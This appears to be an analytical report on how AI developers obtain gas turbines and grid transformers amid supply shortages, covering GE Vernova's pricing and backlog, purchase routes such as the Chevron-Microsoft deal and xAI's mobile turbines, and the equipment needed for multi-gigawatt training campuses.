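The most widely quoted price, $2,500 per kilowatt, is an estimate for building a whole combined-cycle plant, although Utility Dive reported it as an estimate for gas turbine orders. The analyst who gave it, Moses Sutton of BNP Paribas, said GE Vernova typically received about 30 percent of that, and Strazik accepted both numbers as a fair illustration of the market. GE Vernova's equipment therefore cost about $750 per kilowatt, or $750 million for a 1 GW plant, and the rest went to the construction contractor and other suppliers.

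That makes outbidding cheaper than the price of a whole plant suggests. A developer that offers GE Vernova twice the going rate adds $750 million to the cost of a 1 GW plant. If it earns a 30 percent margin on H100s rented at $2.40 an hour, it recovers the money if the plant starts just under two months sooner, or about seven months sooner if a delay only postpones its profit rather than eliminating it.

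Prices have gone up since then. In January 2026, Strazik said that reservations cost 10 to 20 points more than the orders already in the backlog, according to Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. Orders in the first half of 2026 came in more than 20 percent above those of the previous quarter, as customers turned these more expensive reservations into orders. Part of the increase came from customers ordering more aeroderivative turbines, which are smaller machines based on aircraft engines and cost more per kilowatt, and more of the steam equipment used in combined-cycle plants.

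ServerNews reports that by the third quarter, the company expected its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. This is consistent with the smaller figure, because prices in late 2025 were already well above that year's average.

GE Vernova has raised turbine prices in steps and relied heavily on waiting time to ration slots, so many buyers have got turbines for less than the richest developers would have paid. Its queue has doubled. If it sold every slot to the highest bidder, the queue should shrink, because the price would rise until few buyers still wanted a turbine at that price.

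### Whether a higher bid moves a buyer forward

Strazik's account of his talks with hyperscalers is the best evidence that buyers can't simply pay to take another customer's slot. In December 2025 he said he wanted to stop dealing with them one transaction at a time, "with us taking up price and you getting grumpy when there's nothing left". Hyperscalers are among the richest buyers in the world, yet they were running out of slots to buy. He asked them instead how many turbines they would need from 2031 onward. If they could have paid enough to displace another customer in 2028, they would have had less reason to discuss turbines for the 2030s.

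Strazik was talking to investors, who like to hear that a product is scarce, but the contracts support what he said. A customer that has paid a non-refundable deposit expects its turbine, and a manufacturer that gave the slot to someone else would risk facing a legal claim and losing the trust of every other customer in the queue. It could pay the first customer to wait, but only if that customer agreed.

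A higher bid can therefore win mainly unreserved slots, and few of those remain before 2031. In December 2025 GE Vernova had about 10 GW unsold for delivery in 2029. By July 2026 it expected to end the year mostly sold out through 2030, with more than half of its 30 GW for 2031 also sold. Anyone ordering in December 2026 is probably competing for less than 15 GW of 2031 deliveries and whatever remains from earlier years. One developer could still buy enough for a very large campus, but paying more would get it a turbine in 2031 instead of 2032, not in 2028.

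Earlier slots can open up when a project slips or fails. In October 2025, Strazik said this had rarely happened, though he expected some dates to move. When a slot opens, the manufacturer needs a replacement buyer that can use the same model in the same period and has a site, a gas supply and a contractor ready. Offering a high price would help a buyer that meets those conditions, but not one that lacks a gas pipeline.

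The remaining option is to buy out a customer that still wants its turbine. Suppose a power company holds a 500-megawatt slot for 2029, and an AI developer holds one for 2031. GE Vernova's equipment for a plant that size costs about $375 million. At a 30 percent margin, having 500 megawatts two years sooner is worth $4.8 billion to the developer, or about $1.3 billion if the delay would only postpone its profit. The developer could therefore pay the power company more than the equipment's full price to swap slots and still gain from the trade.

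Public examples of such trades are surprisingly rare, given the potential gains. Manufacturers may be refusing consent. A regulated utility may also have little reason to sell, because it might have to pass the gain on to its customers and would need another way to supply them with power. An independent power company has more freedom, but it can often make a similar profit by keeping the turbine and selling the developer electricity. Some trades may also be hard to see, because a developer can buy the company that owns a project and may get the slot with it, without a formal transfer.

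### What manufacturers want besides a high price

A turbine sale brings in service revenue for decades. In 2025, gas and steam services generated about $12 billion of the $19 billion in revenue at GE Vernova's power division, and almost all of its profit. The company expects at least $22 billion a year from these services by 2035. A turbine has its first major overhaul four or five years after delivery, and Strazik said servicing is worth more than the sale even after discounting for the wait.

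This makes a one-off surcharge less attractive to manufacturers. An extra 20 percent on the equipment for a 500-megawatt plant is worth $75 million to GE Vernova. The company could lose more than that if it sold to a customer that would seldom run the machine instead of one that would run it around the clock for 20 years and buy a long service contract.

That preference doesn't always favour utilities. An AI campus that relies permanently on its own gas plant would be an excellent service customer, because training uses power day and night, but a campus that plans to connect to the grid after a few years and keep its turbines as backup would be a worse one. Strazik expects many of the smaller turbines now going to data centres to become backup once the sites have grid power.

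Servicing also takes up manufacturing capacity. GE Vernova assumes that by the mid-2030s, some of the capacity it is now adding will go to making parts for turbines already in operation. Owners with long-term service contracts will have a claim on those parts, and a new customer can't easily outbid them.

Creditworthiness matters too, because the manufacturer commits capacity years before it receives the full price. Hyperscalers and large utilities are both strong credits. A young data-centre builder that depends on a single tenant looks riskier, although a large non-refundable deposit offsets some of that risk.

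Repeat business is another advantage. GE Vernova's sixth contract with the grid operator TenneT for a high-voltage direct-current link in Germany had exactly the same scope as the first five, which makes the work more predictable and cheaper. An AI developer could offer something similar if it ordered the same substation for every campus, rather than a single unusual transformer in a hurry.

GE Vernova has also kept its customer base broad, with about 100 turbine customers in 26 countries. A manufacturer that sold every slot to AI companies would earn more today but suffer badly if those companies stopped building. The industry has seen demand collapse before. Around 2000, independent American power companies ordered far more gas turbines than they could use. When their market collapsed soon afterwards, they cancelled orders and resold machines they had never installed.

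### Who holds the slots

In October 2025, hyperscalers held about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations, according to Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue, reaffirms outlook as orders jump*. That was about 10 GW. Strazik put their share of firm orders at 10 percent that December, or another 3 to 4 GW. Their reservations and orders together made up about a fifth of the queue.

In July 2026, GE Vernova said data centres made up about 20 percent of its contracted gigawatts, or 23 GW. Its October results gave the same percentage, which ServerNews treats as a share of customers, though that may be a misreading. The categories differ slightly, since not every data-centre buyer is a hyperscaler, but the share seems to have changed little while the queue nearly doubled. Between October and July, AI buyers added about 10 GW and all other buyers added more than 40 GW. Strazik had expected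 hyperscalers to make up about a third of future business, so the shift toward them has been slower than he forecast.

These figures make it unlikely that AI developers are pushing everyone else out of the turbine queue. But the figures are global, and the US share may be much higher. They also classify turbines by who signs the contract, so a turbine that an oil company or utility buys to power a data centre, as Chevron did for Microsoft, can be counted under traditional customers. The true share of turbines that will serve AI is therefore probably above 20 percent.

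### How double ordering inflates the queue

Backlogs can overstate demand because several contracts may be for the same future power plant. A developer that needs 1 GW might reserve it with both GE Vernova and Siemens Energy and use whichever turbines suit it better. Duplication can also be unintentional. If three power companies compete to supply the same 1 GW campus and each reserves enough turbines for it, manufacturers record 3 GW of demand. The queue then looks longer, which prompts other buyers to reserve earlier and lengthens it further.

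Non-refundable deposits discourage buyers from reserving spare slots, but they deter AI developers less than utilities. A deposit of 20 to 25 percent on equipment priced at $750 per kilowatt comes to $150 million to $190 million for 1 GW, about the margin a developer loses when a campus of that size opens two weeks late.

Nobody has published a reliable count of duplicates, but GE Vernova's later orders suggest that most of its earlier reservations were real. It had 29 GW of reservations outstanding in September 2025, which Strazik expected to become orders within about a year. By June 2026 its backlog of firm orders had grown by 20 GW, even after it shipped at least 3 GW, so customers had placed at least 23 GW of new firm orders in nine months. Some of those customers may never have held a reservation, but the total would be surprising if much of the 29 GW had been speculative.

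The newer reservations are harder to judge because their holders may still lack a contractor, a gas supply or permits. These reservations totaled 63 GW in June 2026, more than twice the amount nine months earlier. If a quarter fell through, about 16 GW of capacity would return to the market, equal to eight months of production at the rate GE Vernova plans for 2028. That would shorten the wait noticeably but not eliminate it.

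Many of the slots that came free would be for 2030 or 2031, because the most recent buyers have the latest dates. GE Vernova would probably offer them first to customers that could sign quickly and already had a site for the turbine. An AI developer with a half-built campus would fit that description better than a utility still waiting for approval.

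## How AI developers buy: directly, through others, or a different machine

A developer without a production slot can still get power by buying electricity or a finished campus from a company that ordered equipment early, or by asking a utility to place the order. It can also order equipment itself, paying more for a different machine if the usual one has sold out. These choices put the risk on different companies and affect the other buyers in the queue differently.

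### Ordering from the manufacturer

In a direct purchase, the developer signs the order, pays in instalments and owns the unit. This is enough for equipment on the developer's side of the meter. A transformer that will become part of the public grid needs an extra arrangement, because the utility has to run it. The utility typically provides the specification and a list of accepted manufacturers. The developer orders the transformer, and the utility takes it over on delivery and installs it.

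A developer that buys its own transformer waits just as long for the factory to build it, but can order it sooner. A utility would rarely order a large transformer for a new customer before it has finished the connection study and the customer has signed a contract. If those steps take a year, a developer that orders on the first day can save most of that year. If the connection then falls through, the developer is left with a $10 million transformer that may not suit any other site, but that loss is small compared with the cost of delaying a campus.

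*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem developers are trying to avoid. A utility tells a data-centre operator that it can supply 500 megawatts in 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it can't get the main transformers or high-voltage breakers any sooner. The paper says all data-centre operators have run into this, but doesn't count the cases. Utilities often pay no penalty for being late, so they have less reason than the developer to order early.

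A utility might refuse equipment from a customer because regulators generally don't let it earn a return on an asset that a customer paid for, so its investors gain nothing from owning the transformer. It may still accept if it would otherwise have to wait two years to sell the power.

Orders from data centres are growing very quickly. GE Vernova took $600 million of electrical-equipment orders from hyperscale data centres in all of 2024 and $900 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Utility Dive. Utility Dive also reported that data centres ordered about $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Arkolith's *GE Vernova's 116 GW Backlog Tests AI Power Demand* puts the total for the first half of that year at more than $5 billion. Average quarterly orders therefore rose about eightfold, from $300 million in the first nine months of 2025 to $2.5 billion in the first half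 of 2026. The 2026 figures may cover a wider group of data centres, and prices have gone up, but neither is likely to explain most of the increase.

Much of this equipment may be of no use to a utility. According to ServerNews, GE Vernova announced in its third-quarter results that one hyperscaler had made its first agreement to use the company's medium-voltage backup power systems, and another had ordered a 6-megawatt solid-state transformer, which converts voltage electronically. Those sales don't deprive any utility of a large power transformer, although making the equipment may require some of the same workers and components.

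Hubbell, an American maker of electrical equipment, reported a similar surge in October 2026. Its sales to data centres rose more than 80 percent in a year, while its sales to utilities slowed somewhat (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). Hubbell was short of components for electricity meters, which mostly go to utilities, and it sells largely different products to the two groups. These are simpler explanations than data centres taking equipment from utilities, though that would also fit the pattern.

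Whether a developer's direct order takes a transformer from a utility depends on what would have happened without it. If the utility would have bought the same unit for the same campus, the order only changes the buyer and comes earlier. If the campus would not have gone ahead, the order adds to demand, and another buyer waits longer unless the factory has spare capacity.

### Buying from a company that ordered early

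Under a power purchase agreement, an energy company builds and owns a plant, and the customer promises to buy its electricity for a set number of years. Some energy companies order the turbines before they have a customer, so they can later offer a delivery date that the manufacturer can no longer offer on new orders.

The best-known example is Project Kilby, the gas plant that Chevron plans to build for Microsoft in Reeves County, Texas. Chevron's partner, the investment firm Engine No. 1, did much of the early buying. Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) reports that the firm secured roughly 4 GW of gas turbines within the past three years, along with transformers and breakers, before it partnered with Chevron. In January 2025, the two companies and GE Vernova announced plans to use seven of GE Vernova's 7HA turbines, its largest 60-hertz class. They had not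 chosen any sites at that point, according to Fortune (2025).

Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Chevron and Microsoft had agreed to negotiate only with each other. In June they signed a 20-year contract for 2.67 GW. Global Data Center Hub put the gap between ordering the turbines and signing the contract at about two years. But in Blum's *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (2026), published that August, Jeff Gustavson, the head of Chevron New Energies, said that the company reserved its equipment "a year and a half ago". That fits the January 2025 announcement and makes the gap about 17 months, though Engine No. 1 may have made its first reservations earlier.

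Chevron expects to deliver the first power in 2028. GE Vernova was taking turbine reservations for 2031 by the time Microsoft signed, so the deal could save Microsoft about three years compared with a new order. Brian Boland, finance chief of Joulent, Engine No. 1's power business, told Argus that buying early was critical to meeting Microsoft's date.

Microsoft pays for this head start through the price of electricity. The companies haven't published that price, but a premium of $10 per megawatt-hour would cost Microsoft roughly $234 million a year if the plant ran at full output, about 23 million megawatt-hours. Over 20 years, those payments are worth about $2.5 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate. A 2.67 GW campus of H100s earning the 30 percent margin used earlier would lose that much from a delay of about ten weeks, so Microsoft could afford the premium if the head start is longer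 than that.

Kilby is not yet evidence that a developer can get power on time. In April, Fortune reported that the first electricity could come as early as late 2027. By June the date was 2028, with expansion to full size continuing through 2031. Construction had not started when the contract was signed, and Chevron expected to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026, according to Barchart.

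Many other companies have made the same bet without finding a customer. Blum lists three very large Texas projects that still lacked one in August 2026: Fermi's Project Matador, Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch and Energy Abundance's Data City. If projects like these fail, any turbines they have ordered could go to other buyers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported in June that turbine availability was surging on the secondary market, where buyers resell equipment. A developer without a place in the factory queue may therefore find more turbines for sale than manufacturers' order books suggest.

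Engine No. 1's turbine order lengthened the wait for later buyers, though it didn't obviously outbid a utility, since utilities could have ordered at the same time. Joulent has also secured the equipment it will need to connect Kilby to the grid eventually, although the plant will start without a connection. Utilities that need transformers and breakers now may be waiting behind an order for equipment that Kilby won't use for years.

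Leases from data-centre builders can work the same way. Crusoe has applied for an air permit for up to 933 megawatts of gas generation at its Goodnight campus in Texas. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect about 665 megawatts of that to come from 19 GE Vernova LM2500 turbines of about 35 megawatts each. Crusoe also has agreements for another 525.5 megawatts at the site under a Texas arrangement that lets a data centre draw on an existing power plant next door.

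Buying power from an existing plant lets a developer avoid the turbine queue. Amazon has a 20-year agreement for 1.2 GW from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count about 2.9 GW of such projects in Texas. But the electricity was already going to other customers. If they still need it, another company has to build a replacement plant and join the queue in the developer's place. Texas regulators review these deals for this reason and can make the data centre cut its use in an emergency.

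### Leaving the order to a utility

Most data centres still get their power from the grid, so the utility orders the transformers for their substations. A utility that owns power plants may also order turbines. Before committing to this spending, utilities increasingly want security, which may be a deposit, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't) or a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for an agreed amount of power even if it uses less. In 2026 the data-centre company Switch arranged a letter-of-credit facility of several billion dollars to back such obligations, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

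These guarantees make it easier for the utility to justify an early order to its regulator, so the developer's money helps the utility compete for a slot instead of taking one from it.

Ordering gas turbines directly is usually the slowest way to get new generation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for gas turbines and generator step-up transformers at three to four years, up from a norm of about 18 months. They estimate that a complete gas plant now takes at least four years instead of two. They expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, because satellite images show too few plants at an advanced stage of construction.

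Georgia shows how large these purchases can be. In December 2025, the state's Public Service Commission approved a plan for Georgia Power to add 9,985 megawatts of generation by 2030, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Three years earlier, the utility had forecast a need for 400 megawatts. The commission attributes about 80 percent of the new demand, or roughly 8,000 megawatts, to data centres.

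Manufacturers may count turbines for this plan as sales to utilities. If so, these turbines could add substantially to the 23 GW of contracts that GE Vernova attributed to data centres in July 2026. But some of Georgia's new capacity won't come from gas turbines, and manufacturers other than GE Vernova may supply part of it.

Georgia Power gets the turbines and its investors earn a return on them, so it has not lost anything to an AI developer here. Other utilities and power companies further back in the queue do lose, and Georgia Power's own customers may too if data centres take priority over replacing old plants. If the expected data centres never arrive, the turbines stay on the public grid and can serve everyone, which is much less likely with a plant built for a single campus.

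### Paying more for a machine with a shorter queue

A developer that can't get a heavy-duty turbine can generate power with smaller machines. Aeroderivative turbines mostly produce tens of megawatts. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as car engines do, and the largest produce just under 20 megawatts. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. Some suppliers rebuild used equipment. ProEnergy, for example, makes generators from the cores of retired aircraft engines.

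Small turbines have advantages besides availability. A 1 GW campus would need about 29 turbines of 35 MW each, so it can start operating when the first few arrive. It also needs less spare capacity, because losing one turbine removes 3.5 percent of the supply, while losing one of three heavy-duty turbines removes a third.

The main disadvantage of small turbines is that they burn more fuel. A modern combined-cycle plant turns about 60 percent of the energy in its gas into electricity, while a small turbine without a steam cycle turns perhaps 37 percent. With gas at $3.50 per million British thermal units, the difference adds about $110 million a year to the fuel bill of a campus that draws 1 GW around the clock. Small turbines also cost more per kilowatt, and fuel cells cost more still, according to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises SemiAnalysis's research. These costs would be a serious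 problem for a utility that sells power at regulated prices, but a frontier developer loses more from a week or two of idle chips than from a year of extra fuel.

Developers have bought many of these machines. GE Vernova sold 61 aeroderivative turbines and 52 heavy-duty ones in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). If all 61 were 35-megawatt models, they would produce about 2.1 gigawatts. TBPN Digest reports that at least 12 manufacturers have each won orders for more than 400 megawatts for American data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues name Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä among the successful newcomers, and conclude that getting around the limits at GE Vernova and Siemens "proved far easier than many had feared".

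The effect on utilities varies by machine. Reciprocating engines and fuel cells add to the supply of generating equipment because they come from different factories and don't need the heat-resistant blades used in turbines. Aeroderivative turbines need these blades, and Foley & Lardner cites delays in making such hot-section parts as one cause of the turbine shortage. A rush for small turbines could therefore partly move the shortage from the assembly line to the companies that cast the blades. New turbine designs won't relieve it quickly, since developing one takes seven to ten years, according to TBPN Digest.

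### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceXAI, has relied on small turbines more visibly than any other developer. Its first Colossus data centre opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in mid-2024 with very little grid power. It started with about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media. Many were mobile units delivered on trailers, so the company didn't have to wait for a permanent power plant. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt* reported that Shelby County gave the company a permit for 15 stationary turbines in July 2025, after months of dispute with environmental groups.

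xAI started on Colossus 2 before the county had granted that permit. It bought a warehouse in Memphis on 7 March 2025, and by 22 August it had installed 119 chillers. By SemiAnalysis's count, these had about 200 megawatts of cooling capacity, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build as much as xAI had built in six. xAI turned to a site just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for power. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had 460 megawatts of gas generation installed or under construction across the two states.

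The turbines in Southaven led to a long legal dispute. The civil rights organisation NAACP alleges that xAI ran 27 of them without an air permit between August and December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*. The company relies on an exemption for "temporary-mobile" equipment, which can run for up to a year without a permit. The NAACP argues that the turbines don't qualify and that their pollution threatens the health of tens of thousands of people nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency has ruled that xAI was using mobile turbines illegally, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*.

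In March 2026, xAI received a permit for a 41-turbine plant in Southaven. The NAACP sued in April, and the company added another 19 turbines to its fleet between late March and early May. In July, it said that removing all the unpermitted turbines would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). In November, Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* that a federal court had since refused to dismiss the NAACP's case. The company also faces up to $6.1 million in fines for alleged water permit violations at its Southaven facilities (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026).

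A fine of that size is hardly a deterrent, because a 1 GW campus of H100s rented at $2.40 an hour each earns $6.1 million in a little over three hours. A court order to switch off turbines would be far more expensive, so the NAACP's lawsuit is a greater threat to this way of building than the fines.

The company has also paid heavily for equipment in order to move quickly. Gizmodo reports that SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, after signing for another $925 million of turbines through 2029 earlier in the year. The premium depends on how much capacity the two deals provide. If they supplied the full 2 GW of computing that Electrek says xAI is aiming for, the price would be about $1,460 per kilowatt. That is nearly double the $750 or so per kilowatt that GE Vernova was charging in late 2025 for the equipment in a large gas plant, though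 the $2 billion covers more than turbines.

The $2.9 billion is still small compared with what the computing can earn. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis put the price of large-scale computing available in the near term at up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, 1 GW would bring in $2.9 billion in about three weeks. The company also buys batteries to go with its turbines, and Tesla recorded $573 million of revenue from SpaceX and xAI in 2025, Electrek reports.

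Few of these purchases took a turbine that a utility was about to install. Utilities do use mobile turbines in emergencies and while they repair power plants, so xAI's demand probably made those scarcer and more expensive. For larger machines, xAI went to the Korean company Doosan, which is supplying it with about 2 GW, according to TBPN Digest. Doosan had spent more than a decade developing its turbine, and a big American order gives it a reason to expand. The purchases also harm people outside the market. According to xAI's permit applications, the combined facilities could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, and residents have to live with the local pollution.

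### How much on-site power developers may build

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that behind-the-meter power will supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028, with its total capacity heading towards 40 GW or more that year. They expect data-centre construction to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. The grid gains only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade, and homes and factories need some of that too. On their figures, the grid's spare capacity runs out by 2027.

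The size of the gap depends heavily on the forecast for data centres, but the need for on-site power doesn't. If developers built only half as much as forecast in 2030, they would still add 42 GW, about twice what the grid could supply even if every new gigawatt went to them. They would have to generate the rest themselves, cut their use at peak times or build less.

Orders already point toward on-site power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis was tracking 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter equipment by September 2026. Some of those machines will be spares and others will arrive after 2028, so the orders don't amount to 75 GW of running campuses. A Bloom Energy survey, cited in Energy Central's *The 2026 Data Center Power Report*, found that nearly a third of developers plan campuses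 powered entirely on site by 2030. Bloom sells fuel cells and gains from the impression that on-site power is spreading, but its result is more modest than SemiAnalysis's forecast.

Most of these sites will eventually connect to the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe on-site power mainly as a bridge while developers wait for a connection. Such a campus buys engines or turbines now and still needs transmission transformers and breakers a few years later, so it adds to demand in both markets. Meta's Ohio campus is an exception because the company designed it never to connect to the regional grid. It needs its own generators for as long as it runs, but it doesn't compete with other buyers for the transformers that a grid connection requires.

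## Whether missing equipment can cap a single training campus

Developers have used these routes to power campuses of about 1 GW. A campus several times larger might need more equipment than manufacturers have left to sell, however much the developer bid. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the top of its range for 2030 at 5 GW. Meta now plans to expand Hyperion, its training campus in rural Louisiana, to 5 GW of computing capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

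### The equipment for 5 GW

Suppose a campus draws 5 GW from the grid at its peak. Its transformers need a higher rating than that, because current and voltage on an AC line don't rise and fall exactly in step, so part of the current does no useful work. The power factor is the ratio of useful power to the total that the equipment has to carry, and 0.95 is a reasonable assumption for a large site. Operators also install spare transformers so that one failure doesn't stop the chips. With 50 percent spare capacity, the substations need:

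*5 GW ÷ 0.95 × 1.5 = 7.9 GVA*

That is about 26 transformers of 300 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each, or near 1 percent of modelled US transformer output for a year.

The percentage makes the order look easier than it is, because the national total includes units too small to serve a campus. Only a few factories build the high-voltage units a campus needs. If one of them finishes 100 a year, the campus would take a quarter of its output. A design with two transformers for every one the campus needs would raise the count to 35. Lowering the voltage in two stages would require a second set, and any new power plants would need their own step-up transformers. But even three times as many units would be only about 3 percent of the national total.

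Suppose the campus runs on its own heavy-duty turbines. The first three gas plants for Hyperion will produce 754 megawatts each, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Seven plants of that size would produce 5.3 GW, but the campus would be short of power if one stopped. Eight would produce 6 GW, so the campus would still have enough power if it lost any one of them.

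Six gigawatts is 30 percent of the roughly 20 GW of turbines that GE Vernova builds in a year. The share falls to about a fifth if the company's figure counts gas turbines alone, because the steam turbine supplies around a third of a combined-cycle plant's output. Other manufacturers could also fill part of the order.

Comparing 1 percent of transformers with 30 percent of turbines exaggerates the difference, because the first is a share of a country's output and the second a share of one company's. The campus's share of a single transformer factory's output would be similar to its turbine share. Turbines still become the limit sooner, because fewer companies make them and their factories are booked further ahead. A 6 GW order would take at least two-fifths of what GE Vernova has left to sell for 2031, which is probably 15 GW or less.

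Connecting to the grid avoids this problem only if the utility has generation to spare, which Entergy does not in Louisiana. Blum (2026) reports in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* that Entergy will build 7.5 GW of gas plants for the campus and Meta will pay for them.

Hyperion's 5 GW refers to IT power, which is what the computing hardware draws. For a hyperscaler's site, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* adds about 20 percent for cooling and other loads, which would bring the campus to 6 GW. Another 20 percent for spare generation would bring the capacity needed to 7.2 GW, close to that of the plants Entergy plans. For a 6 GW load, the campus's substations would need about 32 transformers instead of 26.

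### How the largest campuses got their power

No campus has come near 5 gigawatts yet. In late November 2026, the largest by Epoch AI's estimate was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana had 1,037 megawatts, and Stargate Abilene had 824. Epoch AI estimates that about 80 percent of such figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could easily be larger than Colossus 2.

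**Colossus 2** runs mainly on gas turbines just across the state line, backed by batteries. Land clearing began in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first 239 megawatts of IT power to October 2025. The site reached 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 in June.

About six months after xAI bought the warehouse, Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* relayed a SemiAnalysis report that the company had secured the power for more than 1 GW, possibly within three months. The site probably passed 1 GW, including cooling, around June 2026, half a year after that three-month window ended. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* made a more cautious forecast that the site would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, and a year later it had almost 1.5 million.

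Power was probably one of several things that slowed the site. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes power infrastructure lagging behind xAI's computing. But Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the turbines could support about 900 MW of IT power and the cooling about 850 MW. It expects the site to have enough power for 1.5 GW in February 2027 but permanent cooling for only 1.39 GW, so extra turbines would not help then without more cooling.

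**New Carlisle**, which Amazon built for Anthropic, runs on grid power. DataCenterNews US's *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that construction started in September 2024 and that seven of 30 planned buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates those seven buildings, with 398 megawatts of IT power, to June 2025. It puts the campus at 626 megawatts in December, 910 in March 2026 and 1,037 in October.

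That made it the first gigawatt campus, in March 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Cleanview probably counts cooling, since 910 megawatts of IT power plus 20 percent for cooling is about 1.1 gigawatts. None of these accounts mentions a delay caused by equipment. A campus with a utility connection therefore reached a gigawatt before any campus whose developer built its own power plant, even though those developers had chosen on-site power for its speed.

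Epoch AI reported in 2025 that Crusoe, the builder of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, was aiming for 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after construction began. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first two buildings could rely on a 200 MW substation that had been there since 2022. A second substation, rated at 1 GW, was incomplete in September 2025 and looked nearly finished in mid-January 2026. At the typical 2024 wait of 120 weeks, its transformers would have been ordered by autumn 2023, about eight months before land clearing began, so the buyer either committed that early or got them faster than most.

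The first building started on time in September 2025 and the second by December. Building permits listed March 2026 as the start date for the third and fourth. Epoch AI estimates that they started in late May, but Cleanview found them still offline in June. Two more had started by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started at the beginning of November. If so, the campus met its 2026 target, although the third and fourth buildings were two or three months late.

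Cleanview doesn't give a cause for that delay. It probably wasn't the large equipment, since satellite images from late March show the on-site gas plant and both buildings apparently complete. Fitting out and testing the data halls could easily take another two months. A missing breaker could also cause a delay that long, and it wouldn't be visible in satellite images.

**Hyperion** has no chips running yet. *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick* (Glick, 2025), given on behalf of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, describes a schedule in which Meta would take power for construction in 2025 and reach full load by 2029. Two of the first three gas plants would arrive in 2028 and the third in 2029. The testimony predates Meta's announcement of the expansion to 5 GW.

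The first phase now looks likely to open earlier than outsiders had thought. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the cluster in late 2029 or 2030, but its *Meta Hyperion* now projects 1,632 MW of IT power starting in January 2028. Epoch AI expected new substations for a 1.8 GW load to enter service at the start of December 2026, more than a year before the data centre needs them.

| Campus | Main power source | Planned | Actual or latest estimate | Known causes of delay |
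|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Own gas turbines, batteries | Power for over 1 GW around the end of 2025 | 946 MW of IT power in June 2026, 1,246 MW in late November | Power infrastructure lagged, and cooling was about as tight |
| New Carlisle | Grid | 2.2 GW when complete | 398 MW of IT power in June 2025, 1,037 MW in October 2026 | None reported |
| Abilene | Grid and own gas turbines | Buildings 3 and 4 in March 2026, 1.2 GW during 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 in late May or later, all eight by about November | Not stated |
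| Hyperion, first phase | Grid, with new gas plants | Full load by 2029 | 1,632 MW of IT power in January 2028 | None reported |

### Delays that no transformer would have fixed

Missing equipment often delays data centres across the industry. Goldman Sachs found that only about 72 percent of data centres due to open within the next four quarters opened on time, and that supply-chain problems and labour shortages were the most frequent causes of delay. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also cites local opposition and reports that these problems threaten even prominent projects backed by large technology companies.

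For several of the biggest AI projects, though, the documented obstacle is government permission. OpenAI's partners plan to run Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, on 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Cleanview reports that in March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked the gas pipeline that would have supplied them. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius and its partner secured 400 MW of ship-type engines for a data centre serving Microsoft, then repeatedly failed to get an air permit.

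Texas went further on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on all new data-centre connections to the state's main grid. Even a developer that already had its transformers would have had to wait. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the accompanying audit could cost projects up to $15 billion.

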